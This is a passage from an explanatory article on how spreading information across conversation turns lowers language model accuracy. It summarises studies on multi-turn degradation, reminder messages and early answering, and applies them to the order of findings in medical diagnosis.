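To see whether a reminder would help, they added a final message that restated every piece. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

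| | All pieces in one prompt | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then all restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The reminder, which put all the information in one message, recovered about half of the loss. The models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received only that message, so something in the earlier conversation continued to affect them.

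In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Spreading the information over several turns lowered the models' scores by 14 to 22 points. To test whether the models' own earlier answers caused this drop, the researchers replayed the conversations with every earlier answer replaced by "Acknowledged". This recovered only 2.7 points on average.

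That average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22 points on a task that involved calling software tools and fell by 13 points on programming. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failed conversations succeeded after the replacement, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these changes may be random, since models don't always give the same result when researchers repeat a run. Still, earlier answers evidently help a model in some conversations and harm it in others.

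Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, propose instead that the model misunderstands what the user wants when the request is incomplete. This probably matters less in diagnosis, where the question is usually clear even when the evidence is incomplete.

If a model's own earlier answers cause the order effect, order should matter less when the model hasn't yet given a diagnosis. The simplest remedy is to collect the findings first and give them to the model in a new conversation. However, models don't always stick to their early answers. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* cites clinical research in which models abandoned correct early assessments in favour of later suggestions.

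Repeated runs matter even more in conversations than with a single prompt. Laban and Hayashi found that a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average when the information came in pieces, more than twice the gap when the original instruction came in a single prompt.

### Stopping before the decisive finding

Order can change the outcome even if the model weighs every finding correctly. In the appendicitis example, suppose that a model gives a diagnosis once its probability reaches 70%. If the tenderness comes first, the probability reaches 75% and the model gives the diagnosis before it receives the blood count. If the blood count comes first, the probability is only 55% after both findings, so the model doesn't give a diagnosis yet and might request a scan.

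Laban and Hayashi found that, on programming and arithmetic problems, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. The early and late attempts came from different conversations, so part of the gap may come from the problems rather than the timing. An early attempt also stays in the text and could harm later answers, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of stopping too soon from the influence of earlier answers.

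If this explanation is right, asking for the diagnosis last should remove the effect, because the model then can't answer until it has all the evidence. When the question came last in the MINT cases, moving the laboratory results changed accuracy by no more than 3.3 points for any of the four models.

Asking for the diagnosis last is harder when the model has to gather the evidence itself, because someone must decide when it has enough. Requiring the model to ask more questions may not help. In *MedRoundsQA*, the medical model HuatuoGPT obtained 37% of the structured information in the record, the most of any model, and MiniMax-M2.5 obtained 11.6%, but both diagnosed 36% of the patients correctly.
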